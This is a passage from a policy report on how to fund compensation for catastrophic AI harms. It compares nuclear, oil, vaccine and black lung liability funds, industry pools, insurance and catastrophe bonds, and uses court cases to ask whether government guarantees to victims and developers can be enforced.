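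Price-Anderson rewards care mainly through its private layer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the policies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium based on the results. The second layer charges all operators equally, whatever their safety record, but it gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety.

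The nuclear industry has worked hard to police itself. After Three Mile Island, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and shares good practice. When one utility's managers ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and federal regulators, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which describes the case, attributes the institute's power to peer pressure, the industry's shared need for public trust and the constant threat of regulation. The deferred charges also encourage self-policing, but it is hard to know by how much.

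The obvious obstacle for AI is the small number of payers. If six developers split the $885 billion shortfall in the hypothetical case, each would owe nearly $150 billion. A scheme with Price-Anderson's current limit would pay less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

### Three funds that charge by the unit

Congress has charged a fee on each unit of oil, vaccines and coal to pay for uncertain harms from these products. The resulting funds are closer in form to an AI levy than Price-Anderson is.

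The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for federal clean-up work and compensates some victims. Its main source of income has been a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products, most recently 9 cents a barrel. The fund grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The worst case, the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, cost BP and other companies about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, roughly seven times that balance. The fund survived because those companies could pay. By law it can spend at most $1.5 billion on any one spill. This cap stops a single disaster from emptying the fund, but it would leave victims at risk of going unpaid if the next company were poorer than BP.

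Years without a large loss create a different problem, because they make the fee look unnecessary. Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 until 2006 and again for all of 2019, and the IRS confirmed that it expired again on 31 December 2025. By then the fund's interest, $362 million in fiscal 2024, exceeded its recent spending, so it was easy to argue against an extension. An AI fund would face the same argument after ten years without a catastrophe, although in the invented case it would hold only about a ninth of what it needed.

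Money is easier to get out of the oil fund than out of the Nuclear Waste Fund. The government may spend up to $150 million from the oil fund each year without a new vote, so money is available on the day of a spill. Other spending goes through yearly appropriations. But the fund can also pay to clean up spills of crude oil from oil sands, which the IRS decided in 2011 was exempt from the tax that supports the fund. A fund that charged US developers by the token and compensated people harmed by any AI model would have a similar gap, since nobody would pay the fee for open models run on private computers.

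*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* singles out this fund as a type that does nothing to encourage care, because the tax on a barrel is the same however safely a company handles it. That is true of the tax, but the wider system does encourage care because the government can recover its costs from the companies responsible for a spill, up to limits that do not always apply. The fund covers what those companies cannot or need not pay. Copying only the tax would leave out the liability that gives companies a reason to be careful.

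The Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund pays people injured by childhood vaccines and certain others. Congress created the programme in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents finances the fund, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. Claimants go to the Court of Federal Claims, which also hears the nuclear waste cases, and do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers pay the same rate whatever their safety record, so the tax does not reward care, and the government relies on regulators to keep vaccines safe. But the tax is a good way to raise money for this kind of harm, because injuries are rare, each is small relative to the fund, and the number of doses is large and fairly steady. The nearest AI equivalent would be a fund for routine injuries, if claims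 records ever made them predictable.

Black lung, a disease miners get from breathing coal dust, is the closest of the three to a deferred liability because it can take decades to appear. Mine operators normally owe the benefits. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays when no responsible operator remains, or when an operator that the government had allowed to self-insure can no longer pay, according to Brookings' *Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (2021). The money comes from a tax of $1.10 a ton on coal from underground mines and $0.55 a ton on coal from surface mines, capped at 4.4 percent of the price. The two rates allow crudely for risk, but the tax does not depend on how much dust a particular mine produces.

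Congress set those rates in 1986 and has not raised them since, although consumer prices have nearly tripled. Congress intended the coal industry to pay for the benefits, but the fund has never raised enough and has had to borrow from the Treasury. Over the years Congress has raised the tax, forgiven or refinanced the debt and changed who qualifies for benefits (Congressional Research Service, *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*, 2019). The industry has also shrunk, so the tax on fewer tons of coal has to cover benefits for miners who worked when production was higher.

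The tax rate fell in 2019, and in 2022 Congress permanently restored the 1986 rates. Income then rose from $180 million in fiscal 2022 to $295 million in 2023. In 2025 the fund took in $281 million and paid $185 million in benefits, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Black Lung Benefits Report* (2026). The Department of Labor's budget request for fiscal 2026 included about $90 million for running the programme. If the $185 million covers only benefits, almost nothing is left for the debt.

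The law center, which represents miners, estimates that coal companies have used bankruptcy to shift nearly $1 billion of their liabilities to the fund since 2014 (Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2025)). Some operators moved the debts into subsidiaries that later failed while the parent company stayed in business. AI developers could do the same by putting a risky model in a separate company with few assets. A fund that covered failed developers would need to make parent companies liable, because otherwise its cover would make this tactic easier to defend.

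### Making rivals pay the excess

Friedman proposes shared residual liability for AI, which is close to Price-Anderson's second layer without any insurance underneath. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which US insurers cover the policies of an insurer that fails.

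The proposal is meant to make developers watch one another. The developer in the earlier example, with $50 billion in assets, would save only $0.5 billion by spending $1 billion to make a $500 billion loss one percentage point less likely. If four rivals with $50 billion each were liable for whatever the developer could not pay, the same measure would save them $2 billion in total, so they would gain by paying for it themselves or pressing the developer to adopt it. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices, share the tools that keep AI systems under control and hire outside auditors. The law might need to exempt such agreements from antitrust rules, which restrict cooperation between competitors.

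But this result holds only if the rivals risk everything they have. Few legislatures would bankrupt a whole industry for one company's accident, so a real law would probably cap what each rival owed. With a cap of $10 billion, the measure would save the four rivals only $0.4 billion. Together with the developer's own $0.5 billion, that makes $0.9 billion, just short of the cost. A cap low enough to keep the industry solvent could therefore remove much of the incentive to prevent the disaster.

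Friedman would divide the bill by how risky each company is, and suggests estimating that risk from the company's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI products. The precedent is federal deposit insurance, which charges banks by a formula that combines financial and risk measures. But Friedman's three measures all reflect a company's size, so a large, very careful developer would owe more than a small, reckless one. A fee on tokens has the same defect. To reward a developer's care directly, the formula would need some measure of safety practice, such as audit results.

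An obvious worry is moral hazard, which means taking more risks when somebody else will bear the loss. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals would owe nothing until the responsible developer had exhausted its own money. The developer would then lose as much as it does under existing law, so the scheme would not make it less careful. Friedman hesitates over this rule because the failing company might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy what was left of it. The alternative is to make rivals pay earlier and treat the money as a loan. Some moral hazard would remain in either case, but Friedman argues that competitors, who can object, would bear it instead of the public.

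Rivals might also be unable to pay just when victims need the money. A catastrophe that frightened customers and investors would reduce the value of every AI company, including those that had to raise billions. A reserve of AI company shares, like the one in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, would lose value at the same time. Treasury securities would be safer, although they pay less in good years.

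### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes

Insurance could also make money available before a fund has had time to save it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout recommends that Congress require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons or critical infrastructure failures. Each policy would cover about $2 billion or more. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would presumably benefit from greater demand, though it did not fund the article.

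Trout contrasts this with a mandate that would cover many companies for all kinds of harm, with limits of about $100 million. Insurers would then exclude catastrophes, sell cheap policies to win customers and wait to see what claims came in. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so Trout would ban captives. The black lung fund shows the risk of relying on a company's own promise to pay, since it now covers coal operators that the government had allowed to self-insure.

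Few insurers would sell the cover that Trout wants. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but the market would probably fail for limits much above $500 million. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The nuclear rate is about 0.2 percent, so AI cover would cost at least 27 times as much for each dollar of protection. Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make insurance companies offer joint cover if the developers do not form one.

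Trout prefers a mutual because its members would share both the losses and the benefits of preventing them. Developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology, as nuclear operators lend staff for inspections. It would also be the only insurer of its kind, so competitors could not copy its safety research and undercut its prices. The drawback is that the companies it inspected would own it. Trout would require the mutual to hold a high financial strength rating, to stop members from pressing it to underprice their risk.

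Insurance rewards care only as far as insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can do this for frontier AI, given the industry's record with cyberattacks. Trout concedes that premiums might depend mostly on a company's size and the industries it serves. Such premiums would discourage rapid expansion, which may be worthwhile, but they would be close to a fee on revenue. Trout's better argument is that insurers can refuse cover to customers who do not take specific precautions. Cyber insurers already require companies to use a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, when employees log in.

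The premium alone would do little to encourage safety. In the example of the $1 billion safety measure, a $2 billion policy would add only about $0.02 billion to the developer's expected saving of $0.5 billion. The insurer would also lose the same $2 billion whether the disaster cost $3 billion or $500 billion, so it would have no extra financial reason to prevent the largest disasters. Any real improvement would have to come from inspections and policy conditions, or from making overconfident managers pay every year for a danger they had dismissed.

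Insurers also have no claims records for an AI catastrophe, and models change faster than records accumulate. Trout finds that insurers have a mixed record of pricing other rare disasters. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. But the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic surprised insurers and caused ruinous losses. Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they know about but cannot measure precisely, and badly with dangers they have not imagined. Some AI catastrophes, such as an attack on a power grid, belong in the first group, and nobody can say how many belong in the second.

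Insurers struggle with deferred liabilities, where harm appears long after its cause. They struggled with asbestos, which workers breathed in during the 1950s and 1960s and sued over decades later. Some policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If a developer published a model, stopped paying premiums and went bankrupt, such a policy would not cover a victim who came forward five years later. To cover all later claims, an insurer would have to price many years of misuse by strangers. A saved-up fund does better because the money remains after the developer is gone.

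### Layered cover and the government's share

Several of these arrangements could be combined in layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sketches such a scheme for catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Its contributors include insurers, brokers, academics and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily agree with every claim. Ordinary insurers would pay the first losses, followed by a developers' mutual, investors through catastrophe bonds, the rest of the industry through shared residual liability, and finally the government. The proportions of the layers are illustrative. Trout and colleagues think private insurance could, with strain, absorb disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to provide most of the cover for larger ones.

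A catastrophe bond solves the timing problem because investors hand over the whole sum at the start, and a trust holds it. They earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The full amount is available in the first year, when the levy in the invented case would have saved up only $10 billion. The bond's price is much higher than the levy's, because investors want more than the expected loss. If they asked for 5 percent a year above the interest on Treasury securities to accept a 1 percent risk, $1 trillion of cover would cost $50 billion a year, five times the fair levy. They would also have to lock up $1 trillion, far more than investors have ever put into such bonds. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market, and Trout and colleagues expect them to play a supporting role in AI.

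Every private layer has trouble with correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business AI systems, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurers may not know how exposed they are, because Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents is in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Insurers could respond to a disaster by withdrawing cover from everyone, as they did for terrorism after September 2001. Contracts and loans required insurance that nobody would sell, so airlines could not fly and builders stopped work on large projects until the federal government stepped in.

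The government can cope with a badly timed loss better than any fund can. A $1 trillion loss would equal about 3 percent of a year's US economic output, and the Treasury could borrow that much even if the loss came in the first year. If the government guaranteed the loss, the $10 billion levy would act as a premium instead of as savings towards a target. In cash terms the two arrangements are more alike than they seem, because the Treasury would spend the premiums as it spent the Nuclear Waste Fund's money. But a guarantee would oblige the government to cover the shortfall, $885 billion in the tenth year, while a fund would owe victims only its balance.

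Charging for the guarantee matters because developers may expect the government to pay even without one. If a disaster ruined a company that the economy relied on, or left thousands of victims without compensation, Congress would be under great pressure to pay. Without a premium, taxpayers carry that risk for nothing. Price-Anderson has brought the government a modest net income, according to Trout and colleagues, while the federal terrorism insurance programme is a subsidy, and there is evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Critics still call Price-Anderson's liability limit a subsidy, since owners do not pay for damage above it. A cap on AI liability would invite the same complaint. Trout defended a cap of around $200 billion, arguing that higher liability would reduce how much developers did without making them more careful.

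A flat premium for the guarantee would still charge careful and careless developers the same. To vary it, officials need evidence of how dangerous each company's models are after its precautions. The government may be better placed than insurers to get that evidence, because it can run classified tests of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected network. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from such tests. If the tests included the safeguards that users would face, a developer could lower its premium by improving them, which isn't possible with a charge on tokens or computing operations. Developers would also have a reason to prepare their models for the tests, so officials would need to keep changing the tests.

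## Who bears the risk if the government breaks its promise on AI

A government guarantee would solve an AI fund's timing problem only if a later Congress honoured it. The case for copying the Nuclear Waste Fund depends on the money staying reserved, and on the government keeping its promise or paying if it does not. Congress has kept the nuclear waste money reserved but spent little of it. Plant owners recovered damages for the missed 1998 deadline because each had a contract with the government, which someone injured by an AI system in 2040 will not have.

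### What the government could promise

The simplest promise would be to compensate victims, which is easy to check because a claimant either receives the money or does not. But the developers who paid the levy would have little reason to sue if the government broke this promise, because they would lose nothing.

The government could instead indemnify developers, paying damages they owed to others. In its contract for new reactors, the *Contract for Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel and/or High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2024), the Department of Energy already agrees to indemnify the contractors who run its disposal facilities against claims from the public. An AI developer with an indemnity could sue if the government refused to pay, but its victims would depend on it to do so. If the developer were bankrupt, its claim on the government would be one of its assets, and victims might have to share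 the money with banks and bondholders unless the law required the government to pay victims directly.

The closest copy of the 1982 bargain would be a government promise to provide a service, such as taking custody of dangerous retired models or helping hospitals restore their computers after an attack. The nuclear promise had a deadline, and on 1 February 1998 anyone could see that the fuel was still at the plants. Emergency response has no such deadline. A law could set staffing levels and response times, but a hospital would struggle to prove that a team had come too late or done too little. Custody of retired models is easier to enforce because it is clear whether the agency has taken the files by a given day. But if the agency failed to take them, the developer would lose little because it could delete them.

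A promise with no date or measurable result would be almost worthless. At the 1996 hearing on the nuclear deadline, a judge compared the government's position to a Yiddish saying, "Here is air; give me money", according to Van Ness Feldman's memorandum. The same criticism would apply to a levy that developers paid in return for "national resilience".

### Taxes, contract fees and trusts

A tax gives the payer no claim to anything in return, even when Congress names a benefit that the money will support. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld a law that ended the Social Security benefits of Nestor, a former Communist Party member whom the government had deported to Bulgaria. He argued that the benefits were his property, but the Court held that a worker covered by Social Security, unlike the holder of an annuity, has no contractual right to payment. Lanza and Nicola (2014) conclude in *Social Security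 Reform* that courts would probably not enforce even a formal congressional guarantee of future benefits, because one Congress cannot bind the next. They cite a retired teacher who lost her case after her state cut her pension from $1,500 to $500 a year, even though the original law had promised the higher sum "annually and for life".

Under an AI tax, developers could dispute the size of their bills but not how Congress spent the money, and victims could dispute neither.

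A fee under a contract gives the payer more protection, because the payer can claim damages if the service does not arrive. But it doesn't stop Congress from spending the money on something else. Van Ness Feldman thought it unclear whether reactor owners would win if they sued over Congress opening the Nuclear Waste Fund to new uses. The Standard Contract ties the fee to the costs of the 1982 Act but doesn't make clear whether that includes later amendments. If it does not, the contract doesn't cover most of the spending on Yucca Mountain, because Congress did not specifically authorise it until 1987.

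In a private trust, a trustee manages assets for a beneficiary, and neither can change the terms. The White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026) explains that the government, by contrast, owns the assets in a federal "trust fund" and can pass a law to change what the fund collects, what it pays and what it is for. Congress's use of the label is often arbitrary. For example, it calls one life insurance fund for veterans a trust fund but not another similar one.

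Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would create this type of federal trust fund. It only authorises Congress to appropriate money from the fund, so Americans would receive nothing until Congress voted for a payment, and they could not sue if it never did.

A trust that victims could enforce would have to be outside the Treasury. The Yankee companies paid for storage from similar trusts, set up for decommissioning. Congress could require developers to pay into a private trust for AI victims, who could sue the trustees for refusing a valid claim. A later Congress could end the payments, but if it seized money already in the trust, it would face the constitutional rule against taking private property without compensation. The government would lose the use of the money. If budget officials treated the trust as private, the payments would not reduce the reported deficit, whereas the nuclear fee did.

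### When Congress may break its own contract

The leading case on broken government promises is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), which arose from another underfunded federal scheme. In the 1980s the government insured deposits at savings and loan associations, known as thrifts, which made home loans. By 1985 the insurance fund had $4.55 billion, but closing all the insolvent thrifts would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion.

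Regulators could not afford to close the failed thrifts, so they persuaded healthy ones to take them over. In return, they let the buyers treat the amount by which a failed thrift's debts exceeded its assets as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards their required capital. Without this concession, the merger would have immediately left one buyer, Glendale, insolvent by about $460 million. In 1989 Congress forbade thrifts to count goodwill in this way. Regulators then seized two of the three thrifts in the case, and the third survived by raising private money.

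Seven of the nine justices held that the government owed damages. Justice David Souter, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that Congress was free to change the banking rules. But the regulators had promised the thrifts a particular treatment, and Souter read this as a promise to cover their losses if the law changed. He cited Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow, who cannot make it rain but takes on the risk that it won't.

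The government also relied on the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government as a contractor is not liable for "public and general" laws that it passes as a legislature. Souter rejected this defense for two reasons. First, the 1989 law was not truly general, because it had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own bad bargains (only two other justices joined this part). Second, even if the law had been general, the government would have needed to show that nobody expected the rules to change and that the contract did not put this risk on the government. It could show neither, because the contracts existed to deal with that risk.

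Suppose the government contracted to cover each developer's liabilities above $10 billion. If Congress later cancelled the cover to save money, developers could probably recover damages, as the thrifts did. If it instead banned the largest training runs for safety reasons, a developer might complain that its cover was now worth less. The government would have a good defence, because the ban would apply to everyone and the contract would not have promised that training would stay legal.

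The protection depends on the wording. Souter distinguished an earlier case in which a thrift lost because its agreement expressly let the government change the capital rules. The Social Security Act reserves Congress's right to alter or repeal any part of it. According to a ruling published by the Social Security Administration, the justices applied that clause to agreements with the states, and California lost its challenge after Congress took away its right to withdraw. In the contract for new reactors, the Department also protected itself by listing congressional inaction among the excuses for delay. Congress could weaken an AI contract with either kind of clause. Three of the justices who voted for the thrifts also thought that the government must make such a promise in unmistakable terms. An AI contract should therefore state outright that the government pays if Congress changes the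 law.

Even a well-drafted contract gives its holder only money, and only after years in court. The thrifts' ruling came seven years after Congress changed the rules.

### A right for people who sign nothing

Nuclear plant owners were a small group of companies, each with lawyers, detailed accounts and a contract. People harmed by AI would lack all of these. Someone who lost $3,000 to an automated fraud could not afford to sue the United States, and many victims would not know which model had harmed them. Towns beside closed nuclear plants are in a similar position to AI victims.

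Developers' contracts could name future victims as beneficiaries, but American courts are reluctant to let outsiders enforce government contracts unless the terms clearly allow it. Congress has a better method, which health insurers tested in the Supreme Court in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020). The Affordable Care Act had created a programme to share insurers' unexpected gains and losses on new health plans from 2014 to 2016. If a plan lost ten percentage points more than expected, it bore the first three points itself, and the government owed it half of the next five and 80 percent of the last two, or 4.1 points in total. Plans with unexpected gains owed the government money by the same formula.

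Insurers' losses far exceeded their gains, leaving the programme more than $12 billion short over three years. In each year's spending bill, Congress barred the responsible agency from using that bill's money to cover the gap. The insurers had no signed contract for the payments and relied mainly on the Act, under which the government "shall pay" the sums in the formula. Eight of the nine justices agreed that those words created a debt and that Congress had not cancelled it by declining to provide the money. The insurers could sue in the Court of Federal Claims and collect from the Judgment Fund.

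Congress could give AI victims the same right. If the law provided that the Treasury "shall pay" an injured person an amount set by a published schedule, the victim would not need a contract, and the government would still owe the money if the fund ran out or a spending bill blocked payment. A schedule would help because a formula had already fixed the sums the insurers claimed. The victim would still have to connect the injury to an AI system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes wide academic support for no-fault compensation when it is hard to show who caused a harm. That would at least spare victims from proving that a developer was careless.

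Small changes to the law's wording could remove most of this protection. If Congress made payments "subject to the availability of appropriations", as it did elsewhere in the Affordable Care Act, victims would again depend on a yearly vote. Congress could also allow payments only from the fund. Social Security has this limit, and Lanza and Nicola conclude that if its trust funds ran short, retirees would keep their legal right to full benefits but have to wait for the money. In the hypothetical case of a $1 trillion loss after five years of saving, the fund would hold $53 billion, or about 5% of the loss. A levy of $10 billion a year would take roughly 95 years to cover the rest, even if nothing else went wrong.

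A later Congress could also repeal the promise. In the insurers' case, the justices asked for clear language, such as an earlier law's statement that a pay rise "shall not take effect". After such a repeal, people injured later would have no claim. People already injured but not yet paid would have a stronger argument, though *Winstar* would be little help to them without a contract. Claimants must normally sue within six years, so for harms that appear slowly, the law should start that period when an official rejects a claim or fails to decide it on time.

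An open-ended promise also puts taxpayers at risk. Congress passed the health programme without a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office and set no limit on the payments. A similar promise to AI victims could appear to cost nothing in the budget until a disaster made it one of the government's largest debts.

### The clause that ends a payer's liability

The U.S. Code releases owners who paid the one-time charge from further financial obligation for their older fuel, and the Standard Contract has a similar clause for all fees. In the contract's version for new reactors, the clause applies only to fuel the Department of Energy has accepted, so an owner who has paid every fee must still store the fuel until the government takes it.

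An AI law that released developers from liability as soon as they paid would be far more generous. In the earlier example, a $1 billion safety measure saved the developer $0.5 billion in expected damages, but with a release it would save nothing. A release would weaken incentives more for losses that the developer could afford. If a developer would have to pay for a $2 billion loss, spending $100 million to make it ten percentage points less likely is worthwhile, since that saves $200 million on average. A released developer would have no financial reason to do so, apart from its reputation. Victims would also lose their claim on the developer's assets and have to rely on the fund.

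*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises the concern that state compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. According to the paper, few scholars want governments to underwrite AI harms completely unless the state is closely involved in the activity or benefits directly from it. Paying for harm caused by a defence system that the government ordered is easier to justify than paying for harm caused by a commercial chatbot.

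Developers may already expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard" and gives two conditions for it. The disaster must be large enough to bring an emergency response, and the industry must be important enough that the government would support it. Developers have less reason to expect a rescue if they think a disaster would bring public anger and harsh new rules. A release from liability would remove much of this doubt, because developers would already have a promise that they would not have to pay.

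One serious reply is that certainty is valuable. Investors can plan for a known fee more easily than for a lawsuit of unknown size, and German nuclear operators paid a premium for a similar release. The government also benefits from being able to sell certainty, and Souter warned that refusing to enforce such promises would damage its practical ability to make contracts. Certainty about who pays can also help insurers. Trout and colleagues suggest making one party exclusively liable for certain AI catastrophes, as nuclear law does, so that insurers know whose risk they are covering.

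A fee can also reward care if it varies with a developer's conduct. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue owed 6 percent under the standard rate but 2 percent if it passed demanding safety tests. If the $1 billion measure were enough to pass the tests, it would save the developer $800 million a year and pay for itself in 15 months. That is a stronger incentive than the $0.5 billion saving under ordinary liability, because a judgment-proof company ignores losses it cannot pay but would have to pay the fee every year.

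The strength of this reply depends on whether officials can tell safe developers from unsafe ones. If developers learn to pass the tests without becoming safer, releasing them from liability removes an incentive to be safe and puts nothing useful in its place. The nuclear fee provides no experience of making such distinctions, because by law every owner paid the same rate. Van Ness Feldman thought the Department could refund part of the fee to an owner who made its fuel cheaper to bury, but only up to the amount the Department saved. An AI law would need to allow different rates explicitly.

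*Winstar* is another reason to keep any release short. If the government sold a developer a thirty-year release and the developer became reckless in the fifth year, Congress might have to pay damages to withdraw it. A one-year release, renewable only if the developer passed new tests, would avoid this. The release should also cover only losses above a high threshold, and lapse if the developer had concealed a danger.

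### Who loses when a design fails

The table shows who would bear the loss under four designs, each without extra safeguards. The contract fee design assumes that the government has promised to cover developers' liabilities.

| Design | Money diverted | Payment refused | Loss exceeds fund | Developer bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax | Victims, who cannot sue | Victims | Victims, or taxpayers if Congress votes relief | Victims, or taxpayers if Congress votes relief |
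| Contract fee | Taxpayers, if developers win damages | Developers until they win in court, then taxpayers; victims of a poor developer wait | Taxpayers up to any cap, then victims | Victims, if they must share the government's payment with lenders |
| Independent trust | Victims, unless they recover the money from the trustees | Victims until a court orders payment | Victims, unless the developer can pay | Victims, for anything above the fund |
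| Pooled insurance | Member companies, then victims if the insurer fails | Victims until a court orders payment | Rival developers up to their caps, then victims | Rival developers up to their caps, then victims |

An independent trust protects best against a government that changes its mind, but it protects least against an early loss because it cannot tax or borrow on the government's credit. A contract fee is strong against an early loss but weak against a government that changes its mind. It creates a claim against the Treasury that covers any amount the government agreed to pay, but the developer holds that claim. Pooled insurance is the only design that makes other developers cover a bankrupt developer's liabilities.

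The thrift insurance fund was also a pool, and it failed in a way that the table leaves out. As the fund weakened, regulators cut thrifts' minimum capital from 5 percent of assets to 4 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1982. They also allowed lenient accounting that overstated the industry's capital by $9 billion in 1984. These changes delayed the fund's payouts but let weak thrifts grow and take more risks. By 1988 the fund was insolvent by more than $50 billion, and by one estimate the crisis cost the public a total of $140 billion. An agency that both ran an underfunded AI pool and set developers' safety rules would be similarly tempted to go easy on a company whose failure it could not afford. Congress should give the two jobs to different bodies.

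### Safeguards against default

Congress could let the fund pay claims without a yearly vote. According to the White House, federal revolving funds can already generally spend what they collect without further legislation. Paying claims this way would prevent the problem that has kept the nuclear money idle, but Congress could still repeal the law, and the fund could still run out. Victims therefore also need the "shall pay" wording, which would let them collect from the Judgment Fund.

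Another possible safeguard is a fee that stops automatically when the government defaults. If the nuclear waste fee had stopped when the 1998 deadline passed, the Department would have had a reason to act, or at least the people waiting for the service would have kept their money. An automatic stop would suit an AI fee that pays for a service to developers, such as custody of their old models. It would protect victims poorly, because developers would save money whenever the government failed to pay an injured person. After that kind of default, the fee should continue but go to a private trust, from which a court could order payment.

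Preset damages would save claimants from proving what a delay had cost them. If an approved claim of $200,000 earned a penalty of 1 percent a month, a victim who waited three years would receive another $72,000 without a lawsuit. The danger is that the government would set the damages it expects to owe. The contract for new reactors caps yearly damages, limits their total to the fees the owner has paid, and allows the owner no other remedy. The fee has been zero since 2014, so an owner whose reactor opened after that and who has never paid a fee would receive nothing, however late the Department was. An AI law should not tie the penalty to past fees, since the earliest victims would then have the least protection.

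If the Judgment Fund paid the penalty, officials would feel little pressure, as the nuclear damages have shown. Taking it from the agency's own budget would put more pressure on them, but would leave fewer staff to process claims.

The most valuable safeguard is to keep developers liable. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets caused a $500 billion loss when the fund held $53 billion. Victims would share $53 billion if paying the fee had released the developer from liability, but up to $103 billion if the developer remained liable for everything the fund could not cover. Remaining liable would also preserve the developer's modest incentive under existing law to avoid causing harm.

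For smaller losses, it matters who pays first. If the fund did, the same developer would pay nothing toward a $40 billion loss, even though it could afford all of it. The developer should therefore be liable from the first dollar. The fund could still pay victims immediately and then recover the money from the developer, as the government does after an oil spill. This would give developers less certainty than a release from liability. Congress could restore some certainty by capping liability for developers that passed safety tests, but victims or taxpayers would then bear the losses above the cap.

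Congress could also supply the missing contract by creating an independent trust to sign one with the government on behalf of future victims. If a later Congress diverted the fund, the trust could sue for damages under *Winstar*, and the Judgment Fund would pay. Congress would then gain little by taking the money, which is probably the best protection one Congress can give against the next. State utility regulators played a similar role for electricity customers when they joined the lawsuits over the nuclear fee.

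The trust would have a strong case if Congress took $100 billion from the fund, because the accounts would show the loss. Its case would be much weaker if Congress cancelled a guarantee before any disaster had happened, because the trust would have to prove what the guarantee had been worth. It could perhaps use the price of replacement cover, but no insurer sells $1 trillion of cover against an AI catastrophe.
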